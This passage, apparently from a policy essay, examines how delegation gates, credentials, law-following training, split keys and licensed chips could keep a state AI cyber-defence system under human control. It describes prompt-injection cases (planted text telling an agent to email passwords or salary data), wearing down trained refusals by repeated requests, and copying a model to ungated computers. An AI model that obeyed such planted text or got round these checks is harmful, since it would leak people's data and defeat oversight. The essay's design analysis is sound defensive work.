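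Suppose the head of government and the judge must both sign before the system enters a foreign machine, and the committee's duty member can object. The night might go like this:

| Time | What happens | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| 3:10 | The system sees someone copying tax files and asks to investigate | Issues a pass to read the tax agency's traffic logs for one hour |
| 3:11 | It starts a copy of itself to study the logs | Gives the copy a pass for one server's logs, which it can't pass on |
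| 3:12 | The system asks to disconnect the tax server | Confirms that two monitoring tools show an intrusion, reserves one of the 200 cutoffs, and allows it |
| 3:15 | The copy finds text that the intruders planted, telling it to email them the staff passwords, and tries to comply | Refuses, because the copy may only read logs |
| 3:20 | The system asks to enter the foreign server and wipe its disk | Refuses for now, asks the head of government and the judge, and notifies the duty member |
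| 3:50 | Both sign | Issues a pass for one wipe of that disk, valid until 4:30 |
| 4:05 | The duty member learns that a clinic uses the same server, and objects | Cancels the pass and any pass derived from it |

At each step the gate also sends a record to the committee and the court.

Surapani and colleagues work through a case much like the one at 3:15, in which a calendar assistant reads an invitation that contains an instruction to email someone's salary details to an outside address. The gate blocks both the salary lookup and the email because the user had asked only for a summary of the week's meetings, so it doesn't have to detect that the invitation is a trick.

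In such cases, a government would need one gate close to the model and another at the mail server. The gate close to the model can detect that a request came from planted text, but an agent might find a route around it. The gate at the mail server can stop any message, but it can check only whether the agent has a valid pass, not why the agent is writing.

The cancellation at 4:05 comes in time only if the wipe hasn't begun. Revocation can block later commands, but it can't restore a disk or retrieve information that someone has already received. If the connection failed at 4:04, nobody would know whether the foreign computer had carried out the command. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping such a request on record as unresolved. The duty member shouldn't assume that the clinic's files are safe just because the pass has been cancelled.

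### A valid pass for the wrong purpose

The pass issued at 3:10 lets the system read the tax agency's traffic logs for an hour. The system could use that access to find the intruders or to identify officials who have been in touch with journalists. The gate would receive the same kind of request and the same valid pass in both cases.

Many websites and apps use a standard called OAuth, which lets people allow an app to read their calendar, for example, without giving it their password. An ordinary OAuth token specifies what the app may reach and for how long, but not what the access is for. Surapani and colleagues found the same gap in all three ways of setting up AI agents that they examined. One was Amazon's commercial platform for agents, which checks every call an agent makes but gives a helper agent the permissions of a fixed role, not a narrower share of what the user delegated.

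Limits can also disappear when engineers turn them into credentials. Zhou and Zhang imagine a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The written policy records this correctly, but the credential says only that the agent may send mail. If the agent sends the summary to Bob, the mail server checks the credential, finds it valid and delivers the message. Every part has worked as designed, and Bob still has the document. To prevent this, a system must satisfy the condition

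α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the policy people approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks engineers built from it. ℰ stands for all the effects those controls allow, and α restates those effects in the policy's terms. All of these effects must fall within ⟦P⟧, the effects the policy permits. The controls allow the summary to be sent to Bob, but the policy does not, so the mail system fails the test.

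Engineers can partly close the gap by turning a purpose into details that a computer can check. The pass for the tax agency's logs could exclude officials' names, cover only connections to unknown foreign addresses, and allow the results to go only to the security team. Someone has to write these details for each kind of task. A model could write them faster, but then the system would be helping to set its own limits, and planted text might cause it to write loose ones.

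The larger gap arises when the system uses many small permissions together. The housing-benefits system could look up one claimant's tax record, then the same person's land record and border crossings, and have good grounds for each lookup. Together, the lookups make a file that no one approved. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security tools and found that none could use an agent's original task to limit the total information it gathers. A government could cap the number of people whose records the system combines in a day, which would prevent a search of two million households but not a thorough search of one political opponent.

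### What the 2026 papers tested

Most of this work has yet to be put into practice. Zhou and Zhang survey other people's systems, and Tomašev and colleagues offer a framework for others to build. Surapani and colleagues rated their three arrangements mainly from published documentation, and one of the three was their own hypothetical.

Ibrahim and Li, who work at a Huawei research center, added their delegation rules to simulated versions of a document-sharing service and a workplace chat service, and measured how long each permission check took. In their largest test, with about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check still took less than 7 milliseconds on an ordinary computer. A few checks were much slower, so the average time was roughly double what it had been without the new rules. The tests did not examine whether a determined attacker could get past the checks.

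At 7 milliseconds each, one computer could check the imagined national operation's 3 million daily actions in just under six hours. Surapani and colleagues expect that fuller checks, which also consider the task and earlier steps, could take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 200 milliseconds, the work would keep seven computers busy all day, whereas human approval of every action would require 25,000 officials. The number of actions is therefore not a good reason to leave any unchecked, as long as software can apply the rule. Intruders could still try to overload the gate by provoking many borderline requests that need the slow check.

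Ibrahim and Li also prove that their rules give an agent access only if a person has that access, an unbroken chain of delegation connects that person to the agent, and the agent is working in the right setting. If any of these conditions lapses and nothing replaces it, the agent loses access. The proof assumes that every attempt goes through the gate and that the people who run the gate record the truth.

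Many organizations don't yet keep the records such a gate would rely on. In a 2026 industry survey cited by Surapani and colleagues, only 28 percent could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. They caution that such surveys may reflect commercial interests, but even a much higher figure would be too low for a system that can attack foreign servers.

### Training the system to obey the law

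A gate controls only the actions that pass through it. A government could add a limit inside the model by training it to refuse illegal actions no matter who orders them, an approach known as law-following AI. Every copy of the model would have this limit, including one moved to a computer without a gate. The limit would also replace some of the protection a government loses when AI takes over from officials who could refuse an order.

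Trained refusals are less dependable than they look, because a leader can keep asking. If a model refuses 99.9 percent of illegal orders and each attempt is independent, at least one of about 700 attempts will more likely than not succeed. A human official who had already refused would remember the earlier request and might tell somebody. A fresh copy of a model has no memory of earlier requests, so this safeguard is missing unless the gate records attempts and limits how often they can be repeated.

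O'Keefe, who favors this approach, concedes that any law has gaps, and a perfectly obedient model could still use them. The break-in abroad could also be lawful at home but a crime in the neutral country, so developers would have to decide which country's law the model should follow.

They would also have to decide whose reading of the law the model accepts. In 2002 the Justice Department told the CIA that its harsh interrogation methods were legal, and a model trained to trust the government's lawyers would have acted on that advice. But if the model were trained to trust its own reading instead, it might overrule elected officials on questions that divide good judges. When the law is seriously disputed, it would be safer for the model to stop and for the gate to send the question to a court.

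The owner can also change the training. Engineers with the model's weights and enough skill can often remove its refusals, and the Pentagon has already treated a supplier's trained limits as a security risk. Law-following AI would therefore protect the public best if no leader could order its retraining alone.

### When the leader commands the gatekeepers

Now suppose the judge refuses to approve the break-in. The head of government phones the engineer on duty at the gate and orders her to record that the judge has signed. The engineer works for the government, and she does it.

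Ibrahim and Li's proof would still hold, because the records would contain the complete chain of authority that the rules require. Their design assumes a single central system that everyone trusts. That assumption is reasonable for a company protecting its files from outsiders, but the design gives little protection from the person in charge. Their rules also start from whatever a person is already allowed to do, so a leader with unlimited access could delegate unlimited access.

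The engineer's false record would be useless if the gate also needed a key that she didn't have. Cryptographers can divide a signing key among three holders so that any two can sign together but none can sign alone. Similarly, staff can use the master key to the internet's naming system only when at least three of seven outside volunteers take part. For the break-in, the head of government and the court could each hold a separate key, and the gate would need both signatures.

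Separate keys work only if separate institutions control them. If a ministry runs the court's computers, it may be able to use the court's key. The court and the legislature would therefore need their own technical staff, buildings and budgets. O'Keefe's proposed research office for Congress could meet this need for the legislature. Changes to the gate's software would also need joint signatures. Otherwise, the engineer could install an update that no longer required the judge's key.

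A determined leader could also bypass the gate by copying the model to computers that don't have one. Licensed hardware is meant to prevent this. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, part of an essay arguing that governments should prevent AGI, describes chips that perform a set amount of computation and then need a new license to continue. Whoever issues the licenses can switch a model off by withholding the next one. Chips could also be designed to run only in an approved location and connect only with approved chips. Phones already use related security features, and the essay claims that the relevant AI chips have the hardware needed for a first version.

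The essay mainly describes governments using these controls to restrain companies and to hold one another to agreements. In a national project, the government might issue licenses to itself. Those licenses would restrain the leader only if other institutions held the keys. For example, each renewal might require approval from any two of the court, the legislature and an independent audit office, so the leader would need to capture two of the three.

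Requiring two of the three institutions to renew the license, rather than all three, also makes accidental shutdowns much rarer. Suppose the license must be renewed every day, and each institution independently responds on 99 percent of days. If all three had to renew it, the system would stop on about 11 days a year. With two out of three, it would stop about once in nine years. But one honest institution could no longer stop the whole system alone, although it could still block a particular operation if the mandate gave it that right.

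The length of the license determines how much a leader could do after losing consent. At 3 million actions a day, a new 24-hour license allows up to 3 million more, and a new one-hour license allows up to 125,000. But if licenses last only an hour, a foreign enemy that blocked the renewal signal for that long could switch off the country's network defense in the middle of an attack. Ordinary security equipment outside the AI system should therefore keep existing blocks in place when a license runs out.

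Hardware controls would also be harder to enforce on a national project than on a stolen phone. A government has the chips in its own buildings, along with skilled engineers and as much time as it needs to find a way around the lock. It could also pressure the manufacturer or buy unlicensed chips elsewhere. The essay concedes that better algorithms could make limits on computation less effective. A system that needed fewer chips would also be easier to run in secret.

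No arrangement of keys can stop soldiers from seizing a courthouse. But the head of government would have to find soldiers willing to seize it, engineers willing to break the locks on the chips, and colleagues willing to keep quiet. An engineer who would add one false record at 3:30 in the morning might refuse to help with an armed seizure. This protection disappears if AI systems loyal to the leader have already replaced the soldiers and engineers, so a government would need to divide the keys before it automated its army and police.
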